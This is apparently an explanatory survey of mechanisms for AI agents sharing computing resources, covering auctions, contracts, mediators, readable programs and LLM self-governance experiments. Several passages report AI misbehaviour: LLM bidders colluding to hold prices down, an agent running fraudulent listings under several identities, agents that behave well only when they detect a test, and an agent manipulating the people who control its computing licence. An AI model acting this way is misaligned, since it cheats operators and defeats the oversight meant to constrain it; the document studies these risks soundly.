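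Suppose three agents each want one of two identical slots. A slot is worth 9 to the first agent, 7 to the second and 4 to the third, so the first two get the slots. Without the first agent, the other two would get slots worth 7 + 4 = 11 to them in total. With it, they get only 7, so the first agent pays the difference of 4. By the same calculation, the second pays 13 − 9 = 4. The third pays nothing.

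The second agent can't lower its price by bidding less, because it pays 4 whenever it wins. If it bids below 4, it loses a slot worth 7. The third agent could win by bidding 8, but it would then pay 7 for a slot worth 4. In general, the payment makes each agent's payoff equal to the total value for everyone, minus an amount that its own report doesn't affect. Each agent therefore does best when the operator maximises the true total, and an honest report leads the operator to do so.

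Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* that if agents can receive any fraction of a resource, each has to report a value for infinitely many possible shares. An AI agent could easily send a long table of values, but it would first have to know them, and an instruction like "finish my jobs as soon as possible" doesn't supply them.

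### The Kelly rule

Frank Kelly proposed the *Kelly mechanism* for communication networks in 1997. Each agent bids a single amount of money, pays it, and receives a fraction of the resource equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids.

Suppose the operator limits use of the cluster to 50 units, worth 50 each, and divides them this way. In equilibrium, each of the four agents bids about 469 and receives 12.5 units, a price of 37.5 per unit. This price equals the corrective fee. The operator didn't have to calculate the fee, but did have to choose the limit of 50.

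Agents with different needs may divide the resource less well. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the total value in equilibrium is at least 75 per cent of the maximum. In the worst case, the whole resource is worth 100 to one company and 50 to each of a very large number of small ones, and smaller shares are worth proportionally less. The total would be 100 if the first company got everything. In equilibrium it gets half, and the total is 50 + 25 = 75. It doesn't bid more because a higher bid would also raise the price of the half it already has.

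Caragiannis and colleagues improve on this guarantee by making each agent's share proportional to its bid raised to the power 1/α, where α is between 0 and 1. All agents pay the same price per unit. At α = 1 this is the Kelly rule. The guaranteed fraction of the maximum is

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²,

which is 89 per cent at α = 0.25 and 99 per cent at α = 0.01. But α can't be exactly zero. The highest bidders would then split the resource equally, and with n agents the total can fall to 2/n of the maximum, or half of it with four.

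The paper also reports simulations of agents that learned how to bid. With ten agents, one of which valued the resource far more than the rest, the average total value was 0.50 under the Kelly rule and 0.92 at α = 0.1. The maximum was about 0.95, so the Kelly rule did worse than its guarantee, which applies only in equilibrium. When the agents' values came from the same range, the choice of α made little difference.

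### What no mechanism can combine

The VCG auction leaves the operator with money, which amounts to 8 in the example above. If the operator divided it equally among the three agents, the agent with a value of 4 would receive 2.67. This agent could bid 6 instead of 4, which would raise the price for both winners to 6 and its own refund to 4.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that no refund scheme fully solves this problem if the operator can't rule out any values in advance. In that case, no mechanism can be strategy-proof, always choose the outcome with the highest total value, and pay out exactly what it collects, all at the same time. The refund on the cluster avoids the problem because the operator there already knows what computing is worth and doesn't have to ask.

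A mechanism can often produce the best outcome and balance its budget if honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average, given that the others are honest. But some agents may then expect to lose by taking part. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can avoid this problem while being incentive-compatible, always efficient and free of outside subsidy.

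Trade in permits won't always correct a poor initial allocation. Suppose one agent owns a permit and another wants it, and each agent's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Under the best possible mechanism, they trade only if the buyer values the permit at least 25 more than the seller does, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

### Allocation without money

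An operator may not want to charge money, for example when the agents serve teams within one company. It can use turns or lotteries instead, but these don't account for how urgent each job is. Artificial credits can take urgency into account.

*Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) analyses a version in which each agent receives a budget of credits that have no value elsewhere and spreads them over several items. An agent's chance of winning an item is its share of the credits on that item, including a small fixed credit that every agent gets. Suppose two agents have 100 credits each. One puts 80 on a daytime slot and 20 on a night slot, and the other puts 50 on each. Without the fixed credits, the first agent would have a 62 per cent chance of winning the daytime slot and a 29 per cent chance of winning the night slot.

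Credits reveal urgency only if agents have more than one use for them. With a single item on offer, every agent would bid its whole budget. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general method for making agents choose when to spend. Agents receive one budget for many rounds, and in each round the operator runs a mechanism designed for money but charges credits instead. An agent that overstates its needs in one round then has less to spend in later rounds.

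In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data and priority slots. The aim is to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *envy test*, under which no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. They accept that equal budgets may not be enough, because more capable agents may bid more cleverly.

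#### Several resources at once

Computing jobs usually need several resources, such as processors and memory. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed *dominant resource fairness* for this case in 2011. An agent's dominant resource is the one it needs the largest fraction of, and the rule gives every agent the same fraction of its dominant resource.

Suppose a cluster has 60 processors and 90 gigabytes of memory. Each of agent A's jobs needs one processor and 3 gigabytes, and each of agent B's needs two processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule lets each agent run 20 jobs, which gives A two thirds of the memory and B two thirds of the processors. If they split everything in half, each could run only 15 jobs.

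The rule is strategy-proof if agents need resources in fixed proportions. If A claimed that its jobs needed two processors each, it would receive enough memory for only 15 jobs. But the allocation doesn't depend on what the jobs are worth, so an agent with trivial work gets as much as one with urgent work.

### Bidders with several identities

The rules above assume that each company takes part under one identity. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that blockchain-based AI markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026 and warns that an attacker can create many of them cheaply. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies one LLM agent that runs fraudulent listings under several identities in a simulated market.

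An agent can manipulate a VCG auction by bidding under several identities. Suppose agent A values two slots together at 10 and has no use for just one, while agent B values each slot at 4. Under honest bidding, A wins both. B can instead pose as two agents that each bid 10 for one slot. Both identities win and neither pays anything, because removing either one would leave the other bidders' total reported value unchanged at 10. B gets both slots, and the total value falls from 10 to 8. This manipulation doesn't work if every agent wants only one of several identical slots, because an extra bid can then only raise the bidder's own price or win it a slot it doesn't need.

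Other rules differ in how well they resist this:

- Under the Kelly rule, splitting a bid between two identities changes neither the total share nor the total payment.
- Under the refund scheme on the cluster, a company that splits its 12.5 units between two accounts collects about 820 in refunds instead of 469.
- Under dominant resource fairness, agent A could open a second account and run about 26 jobs instead of 20, while agent B's total would fall to about 13.
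- With equal credit budgets, every new account brings a new budget.

As with reputations, the simplest remedy is to attach refunds, shares and budgets to a verified company. The operator must then decide how to count a copied agent. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulates three sets of rules for copying. In the first, each copy was a new supplier with its own account. In the second, the original owner licensed the copied skill, so no new participant appeared. In the third, copies were successors that shared some of the original's obligations. The agents completed the same 64 tasks in the same way under all three, but the number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively. The simulation shows that copying an agent does not have to create another claim on the resource, but it did not test which rules give better incentives.

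### Bidders that learn

The guarantee for the Kelly rule assumes that agents reach the equilibrium. In *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games*, Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues (2026) studied simulated bidders that adjusted their bids every round. They proved that, under certain conditions, bids converge to the equilibrium if all agents use the same learning method. Agents that chose the best response to the previous round's bids reached it within 15 rounds, while other methods often took hundreds.

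When agents in a group used different learning methods, their bids did not always converge and sometimes kept oscillating. Their average payoffs still stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.655 in equilibrium. An operator may therefore not need all bidders to learn in the same way, although an agent's payoff in a single round could be much lower.

LLM bidders may also learn to keep prices down together. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested two agents whose equilibrium bids were 0.5 each. Their prompt explained that if both cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also advised them to signal with low bids and punish a partner that took advantage. In one run they soon reached bids of 0.1 and 0.2. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the operator's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2.

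The resource is still divided equally, so the lower bids matter only if the operator needs the revenue or uses the price to decide how much capacity to build. In larger groups, the agents coordinated on lower bids only if they could see one another's bids. An operator can make such coordination harder by publishing only the total.

### Permissions that change over time

An AI agent continues to act after an auction has allocated the resource, and the operator may not see everything it does. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyses mechanisms that also control an agent's future access to tools, computing power and deployment. These mechanisms must give the agent a reason both to report honestly and then to act as recommended, because it could combine a false report with a different action. Tian proves a version of the revelation principle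 for this setting.

An operator can use future permissions instead of fees as an incentive. On the cluster, a defector would lose 625 if the operator shut it out for one round, and the other agents wouldn't have to punish it. The model also covers cases where agents can understate their abilities but can't demonstrate ones they lack. Better monitoring gives the operator more options, although revealing everything it finds isn't always best. Tian's results are theoretical, and a mechanism of this kind can't respond to events its rules don't describe.

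*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an agent affects decide how much computing power it receives. In each period, they spend a special currency to support or oppose the agent. The mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares each sum, so the same total counts for more when it comes from more people. Five supporters who contribute 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 scores only 36.

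If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the agent receives a computing licence that lasts until it is used up or expires. A larger margin gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety limit that no contribution can raise. Chandra and colleagues consider the scheme suitable for agents that allocate a city's electricity or a shared scientific computer, but not for consumer chatbots or weapons.

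The scheme depends on verifying that each contributor is a different person. If the opponent could split the 36 among nine false identities, the opposing score would rise to 324. The agent has no currency to spend, but it may be able to influence the people who do. Chandra and colleagues call this manipulation of people the central open problem.

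## Contracts, mediators and readable programs

An operator that controls the resource sets prices and quotas. The four agents on the cluster could also bind themselves by signing a contract, delegating their choices to a mediator, or running programs that the others can read. With any of these, a selfish agent can do best by using only 12.5 units.

### A contract with payments for overuse

A *contract* is an agreement that makes payments between agents depend on what they do. Suppose the four agents agree that anyone who uses more than 12.5 units pays 37.5 for each extra unit, split equally among the other three. An agent that uses d extra units then loses d² overall, as it would under the corrective fee of 37.5. Without a contract, an agent's best deviation is to use 31.25 units, so that it gains 352 and the others lose 703 in total. Under the contract, the defector pays the others 703,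 which covers their loss.

The only equilibrium under this contract is for each agent to use 12.5 units. No money changes hands there, so unlike with the fee, an operator has no revenue to refund. At a rate of 37.5, an agent would still gain by overusing if the others used very little. Raising the rate to 75 would remove that gain, however much the others used.

The contract should take effect only if all four agents sign. If one refuses, everyone goes back to 20 units, and the agent that refused earns 400 instead of 625. If the contract bound only its signatories, an agent could earn 977 by staying out while the other three restrained themselves. It would earn more by staying out no matter how many others had signed, so the decision to sign would itself be a prisoner's dilemma.

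Someone also has to measure use and collect payment from defectors. If the enforcer catches only half of all violations, the rate must double to 75 to have the same effect on average. Requiring a deposit avoids the need to collect payment afterwards. Forfeiting 352 is enough to cancel the gain from one round of defection, but fully compensating the others takes 703. A contract can only charge for actions that it covers.

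### One-sided promises

An agent could also promise payments without asking the others to sign anything. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) analyses games in which all players announce binding promises to pay one another before choosing their actions. With two players, such promises often fail to produce the best outcome, even though some available promises would produce it.

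In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two agents earn 3 each if both restrain themselves and 1 each if both overuse the resource. If each promises to pay the other 2 for restraint, neither gains by overusing. But A can do better by changing its own promises. It offers B slightly more than 1 for restraint and promises to hand back the 2 that B would pay if A restrained itself. A then overuses, B restrains itself, and A earns almost 4.

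Jackson and Wilkie prove that in a two-player game, promises can support an outcome only if each player earns at least what it could secure by being the only one to make promises. In this game that is 4 each, but the two agents can earn at most 6 in total. If overusing against a restrained partner yielded 4 instead of 5, promises could support mutual restraint.

Promises would also fail if only two agents shared the cluster. Either agent could commit to using 60 units and pay the other 400 to use none, leaving itself with 2,000. They cannot both earn 2,000, because the maximum total is 2,500.

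With three or more players, an agent can commit itself by promising to pay each of the others a large sum if it breaks its word, because no single one of them would profit from refunding the whole amount. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can then support any outcome in which every player does at least as well as in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. On the four-agent cluster, this includes 12.5 units each. But every original Nash equilibrium also remains an equilibrium, including 20 units each, so promises make restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party that holds deposits.

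A signed contract has a similar weakness, because one of its parties can later make a promise that undoes part of it. Jackson and Wilkie suggest adding a clause that rules out any other contract between the same parties.

### Early work on contracts among learning agents

Before LLM agents were common, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added contracts to games played by agents that learn by trial and error. They proved that if the agents can observe the full state of the game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal.

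That removes the bad equilibrium, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that contracts of this type can divide the gains very unequally. If one agent on the cluster could make the other three a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would propose 50 units of total use and payments that left each of them with just over 400 and itself with almost 1,300.

### A mediator

Agents may delegate their choice to a *mediator*, a third party whose plan they know in advance. On the cluster, the mediator could use 12.5 units for each agent if all four delegate, and 20 units for each delegator otherwise. If one agent stays out, the other three use 20 units each, so it earns at most 400 instead of the 625 it would earn by delegating. The mediator needs no payments, but the agents must trust it to follow its plan.

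If nobody delegates and everyone uses 20 units, no agent gains by delegating alone, so the bad equilibrium exists here too. It is fragile, however, because an agent also loses nothing by delegating alone.

The plan works because the mediator stops limiting its delegators' use of the resource if any agent stays out. Suppose it instead did whatever was best for its delegators. If three agents delegated, the mediator would use 33.3 units for them in total. The fourth agent would also use 33.3 units and would earn 1,111. An agent would never earn less by staying out than by delegating, so the arrangement would fail.

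*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) tested a mediator with learning agents in a three-player public goods game. When the mediator only maximised its delegators' total payoff, two agents delegated to it and the third exploited them. When the mediator also had to give every agent a reason to delegate, the agents reached the social optimum.

Under a strict mediator, one agent's mistake loses the benefit of delegating for everyone. If each of the four agents independently delegates 90 per cent of the time, all four do so in only 66 per cent of rounds. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, raise this objection to mediators that punish, and propose one that tries to help the agents that delegate without making anyone worse off.

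On the cluster, such a mediator could respond to an outsider that uses 20 units by taking 13.3 for each of the other three agents. They would earn 533 each instead of 400. But the outsider would earn 800, more than the 625 it gets by delegating, so a mediator that responds this way gives agents a reason not to delegate.

### Programs that read one another

Agents could also commit themselves by showing one another the code that makes their choices. Moshe Tennenholtz formalised this idea in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then picks an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if no player gains by submitting a different one.

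On the cluster, each company could submit a program that uses 12.5 units if the other three programs are exact copies of it, and 20 otherwise. A company that submits anything else faces three agents using 20 units each and earns at most 400. In a single round, programs of this type can support as wide a range of outcomes as the folk theorem allows patient players in a repeated game.

Comparing the text of programs is brittle, because one extra space would end the cooperation. Later designs examine what the other program does. A program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it.

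Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that two copies of DUPOC cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. This seems circular, since each must prove that the other's search will succeed. But it follows from a version of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.

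Other pairings are harder to predict. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, while CUPOD cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices, and DUPOC cannot be the one that cooperates while the other defects. A program that cooperates by default can therefore lose out even against one that is willing to cooperate.

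A program can also simulate the other program and copy its choice. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε, each cooperates without running the simulation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program with this design and a proof-based one can cooperate with each other in equilibrium, so companies do not all have to use the same design.

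Larger groups are a problem for this method. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those starts more. With three others, as on the cluster, the average is 3 − 3ε, so the simulations keep multiplying unless ε is at least two thirds. But if the other three restrained themselves unconditionally two thirds of the time, a defector could use 27.5 units and expect to earn about 756, so the threat would no longer deter it.

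### When agents can read only part of the program

LLM agents are much harder to read than these programs. Other agents may know which model an agent runs on, or see its prompt, without being able to prove what it will do. Duclaux and colleagues analyse such partial transparency in two-player games. If each player can make its program take any action without changing what the other observes, the possible outcomes are those of the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. Publishing an agent's prompt would therefore not help if its company could secretly override the prompt.

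Testing an agent's behaviour leaves a similar gap, because an agent that can tell a test from real use can behave well only during the test. Partial information can still help programs cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation in equilibrium, and more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs can read, because the best reply to a program that always defects is to defect.

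### CoopEval's theorem and experiment

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation in a benchmark called CoopEval. They first proved that if every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, a mediator or a contract can support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repeated play can do the same if another round is likely enough, and so can reputation if the records also cover partners' earlier partners.

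In the proof for mediators, as on the cluster, the mediator implements the better outcome if every player delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. In the proof for contracts, any player that does its part receives a large payment from each of the others. This makes doing its part each player's dominant choice, and the payments cancel out if they all do so. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in every case, so the theorem does not predict what agents will do.

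The experiment had six models play four social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets 2 more and the more expensive one gets 2 less. Each seller therefore gains by undercutting the other by 1, until both charge 2.

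The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In the mediator and contract versions, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on the proposals. They then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. The contract took effect only if everyone signed.

The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column shows the average after the higher-scoring models had spread through the population.

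| | All four games | Public goods game only | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.03 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.33 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partners' records | 0.321 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.227 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Mediators | 0.695 | 0.47 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

Almost all of contracts' lead over mediators comes from the public goods game, the one of the four games most like the cluster. One likely reason is that three agents, rather than two, had to delegate to the mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen often did not. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Agents accepted contracts more reliably than they delegated, and once a contract was in force, the best action was easy to work out.

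The agents' own designs were mostly sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, only 50 to 67 per cent of most models' contracts did so. Bad proposals did limited damage because the agents voted on them, so one good design was often enough.

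Contracts also moved points between agents. In the public goods game, where everyone earns 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does, Qwen earned an average of 1.78 under contracts and Claude only 0.85. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions, but it shows that an agent can sign a contract and earn less than if nobody had contributed.

### Why selection raised the scores

Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection over 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of the six models and increasing the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated often, and the score fell. Copying successful users also spread selfish agents in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where no rule bound the agents either.

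With repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperation usually yielded higher payoffs than defection. Models that failed to delegate or broke off cooperation did worse and became less common, and the remaining models cooperated almost all the time. The models did not learn during this process, so the near-perfect scores describe what would happen if users switched among these six models according to their payoffs. A new model built to exploit the others could change the result.

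### What the scores rank

Tewolde cautions that the scores compare particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms, because the experiment included only one or two versions of each. The proposals and votes may have helped mediators and contracts by giving the agents a single design to agree on. In the reputation versions, the agents had no shared rule for judging records. A version with an agreed rule might do much better.

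The ranking also changes with the game. In the trust game, repetition came first with an average of 9.3 points out of 10, ahead of mediators at 8.8 and contracts at 8.7. In a stag hunt, which the researchers left out of the overall scores, the simpler form of reputation came first with 4.96 points out of 5. Contracts came last among the mechanisms with 4.33, but agents without any mechanism earned only 3.67. Qwen did no better with contracts than without any mechanism, and GPT-4o did only slightly better, possibly because contracts complicated a simple coordination problem.

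The experiment also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost, and its mediators always followed their published plans. Companies sharing a real cluster would have to pay for enforcement and trust whoever provided it, whereas repeated play needs no outside enforcer.

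## Rules that agents write and vote on

A contract can fix how much of the cluster each agent uses, but companies that share it for years will also have to admit newcomers, settle disputes and adapt the rules to new conditions. The best-known checklist for such arrangements is Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles, from her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies them to shared data, models, energy and computing power.

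### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested two ingredients of self-government, communication and penalties, separately and together. People repeatedly divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose average return fell as the group put more into it, much as on the cluster. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could pay to penalise one another, and a third set talked once and could then impose penalties.

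Standard theory predicts that penalties will help no more than talk, because a selfish person won't pay to punish someone when the whole group shares the benefit. Ostrom and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people can make credible commitments without an outside enforcer. According to Janssen, Lee and Tyson, later experiments on various social dilemmas found that both talk and costly penalties have a significant effect. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports one such experiment, run with Ostrom, in which talk helped more than penalties.

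Communication also helped the agents in GovSim. But people may keep a promise because breaking it feels wrong, and an agent instructed to maximise its own payoff may not have that motive. A proposal for the cluster should therefore include penalties.

### A proposal for the cluster

The table gives the four companies a short set of rules, with one clause for each of Ostrom's principles. The numbers suit only this cluster. Ostrom (2009) warned in *Beyond Markets and States* that "one-size-fits-all" policies don't work.

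| Principle | Clause |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | The members are the four named companies. All of a company's accounts count as one. |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Each company may use 12.5 units per round and pays a quarter of the running costs. |
| Users can help change the rules | Three votes out of four can change the cap, which must be the same for everyone. Other changes need all four. |
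| Monitors answer to the users | The operator audits each company in a quarter of rounds, chosen at random, and shows all four the results. |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | A company pays 150 for each unit over the cap. A second breach within 100 rounds also brings one round of suspension, and a third brings ten. |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A company can appeal within a day to a person whom all four have chosen. |
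| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The cluster's owner agrees in writing to apply these rules. |
| Larger systems have several layers of rules | If the data centre cuts the cluster's power, the cap falls in proportion. |

The proposal should also state its assumed payoffs and detection rate, because the penalties depend on them. An agent that uses 31.25 units instead of 12.5 gains about 352. If the operator catches one breach in four, the fine must be at least four times that gain, or about 1,406, to cancel it on average. That is more than two rounds of earnings, so each company should pay a deposit, say 3,000, before it joins.

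A flat fine of 1,406 would punish a job that overran by one unit as heavily as deliberate overuse. The proposal instead charges 150 per extra unit. If audits catch one breach in four, this averages 37.5 per extra unit, the same as the corrective fee, so overuse of any size loses money. The per-unit fine also works better if the operator has overestimated the detection rate. If audits catch only one breach in five, a selfish agent would again take 18.75 extra units under the flat fine, but only 3.75 under the per-unit fine.

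If penalties began with a warning, as rising penalties often do, a selfish agent would overuse the cluster every round until the operator first caught it, which would take four rounds on average and earn the agent 1,406. The first fine therefore has to be large enough to deter a breach without help from the later penalties. Lenient appeals would also weaken deterrence. If the person hearing appeals overturned half of all correct findings, the operator would in effect catch one breach in eight, and the fines would have to double.

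In a commons, the users have the power to change the rules. Garrido-Merchán considers this the clearest difference from a company, where owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which sets them by law. On the cluster, that power needs limits because three companies could vote to expel the fourth and split the 50 units among themselves, which would raise their payoffs from 625 to 833 each. The proposal therefore requires all four companies to approve any change in membership.

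### Laws written as code

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the rules or gave agents a narrow choice of designs. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own rules. The experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds law-making to the 12-round GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents also needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortage from its savings starves and leaves the game for good.

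After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove members. Software tests every proposal on a copy of the game and returns any errors to the agent that wrote it, which has two chances to fix them. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects before they vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

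Rehm tested eight models, running each five times in every condition. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A run also counts as a success if the agents removed some members by law.

| | No law-making | Laws by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ample fish for five agents | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

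The improvement under abundance was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons that Rehm made (p = 0.21). The effect of laws also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none of five runs without laws and in four with them, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes without laws to one with them.

### Why the agents voted down the laws they needed

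In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields 28 units per round, enough for only four agents. The agents saw that the group was too large. They proposed 118 laws whose preview named members for removal, but passed only two. Ninety-one of the proposals would have removed at least two agents at once. Agents that a law would have removed voted for it 6 per cent of the time, and even those it would have spared did so only 18 per cent of the time. The only one of the 91 to pass removed four agents, including its author, and its run was the only one of 40 to finish without starvation.

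Almost all of the removal laws set a general test instead of naming agents, so the agents that wrote them learned from the preview whom they would remove. In runs without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time if it would remove only other agents and 19 per cent of the time if it would remove the agent that wrote it.

Rehm tested how the ballot itself affected votes by showing agents several versions of a law from one run. Approval was 8 per cent when the law would remove an agent at once and the preview named that agent, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. These versions differ in both naming and timing, so Rehm ran a follow-up that separated the two factors.

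| | Agent named | Agent not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal at once** | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| **Removal in a later crisis** | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Delay affected approval more than anonymity did. Naming mattered mainly when the voter was the one at risk. When removal was delayed, naming lowered approval by 39 percentage points if the law would remove the voter, and by about 5 points if it would remove someone else.

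Most of the voters mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so they had not simply missed what the delayed law would do. When Rehm showed them the full program instead of the summary, approval fell for both versions, to 35 per cent for the delayed one and 4 per cent for the other.

A reasonable argument for voting on such rules early is that people who disagree about particular outcomes can still agree on rules if they don't know how the rules will affect them. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) draws this idea from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In Rehm's test, however, the ballot also listed every agent's recent catch, so a careful voter could have worked out who would be removed. The voters' uncertainty came partly from how the ballot presented the law.

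A short note at the top of the prompt could also reverse the result. In a separate test with too few fish for five, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time. That rose to 91 per cent with a note about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 per cent with a note telling them to put their own survival first. The duty note also included praise for hard choices and a promise that the group's survival would reward them. Even so, results this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of what the agents would choose under a different prompt.

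### A treasury, more reasoning or a dictator

Extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the success rate in the harshest version from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, the agents passed far more laws, and all eleven successful groups removed members. With the 100-unit treasury, the agents hardly proposed any removals, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, and 29 of the 40 groups starved or collapsed.

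Rehm also let one agent in each group pass laws without a vote. That agent enacted every removal law it wrote, yet only 15 per cent of these groups succeeded, and the difference from majority rule could be due to chance. The vote was therefore not the only obstacle. Sole rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than voting groups did. Timing may have mattered too. Across the experiment, all seven runs that first removed someone in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. But the groups that acted early may have been better organised in other ways.

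The companies on the cluster can't store processor time the way the agents stored fish, but they could put fines and contributions into a fund that buys outside capacity when one of them runs short. Then they wouldn't have to vote on whose jobs to drop.

### Elected leaders

A group can also choose a leader to propose its policy. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to the same fishery. In most runs, eight agents fished for up to six rounds. Four of them were candidates, with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate wrote a programme, the others voted, and the winner opened the group's discussion and reported on the harvest. The leader could not force anyone to comply, because each agent still chose its own catch in private.

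Across three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more fish in total than groups without leaders and lasted 129 per cent longer. Voters usually chose candidates who cared about the group. Part of the gain may come from the presence of altruists rather than from elections, since altruists take little for themselves whether or not they win and the leaderless groups had none.

The leader's character seems to matter more than the vote. In the GPT-4o groups whose prompts asked for honesty, the average total catch was 118 without a leader and 179 with an elected one. It was 221 when the researchers appointed a leader who balanced its own interests with the group's, and 101 when they appointed a competitive one. An election is therefore most useful when nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance. It also depends on good candidates. When most were self-interested and the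 prompts allowed deception, the catch was 122, hardly better than with no leader.

### Planners that learn the rules

A designer can train a separate program to find rules instead of asking agents to write them. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, with two simple learning agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken. The program, a planner, observed the agents' moves and gave them rewards and penalties, which it chose by predicting how each would change what the agents learned next.

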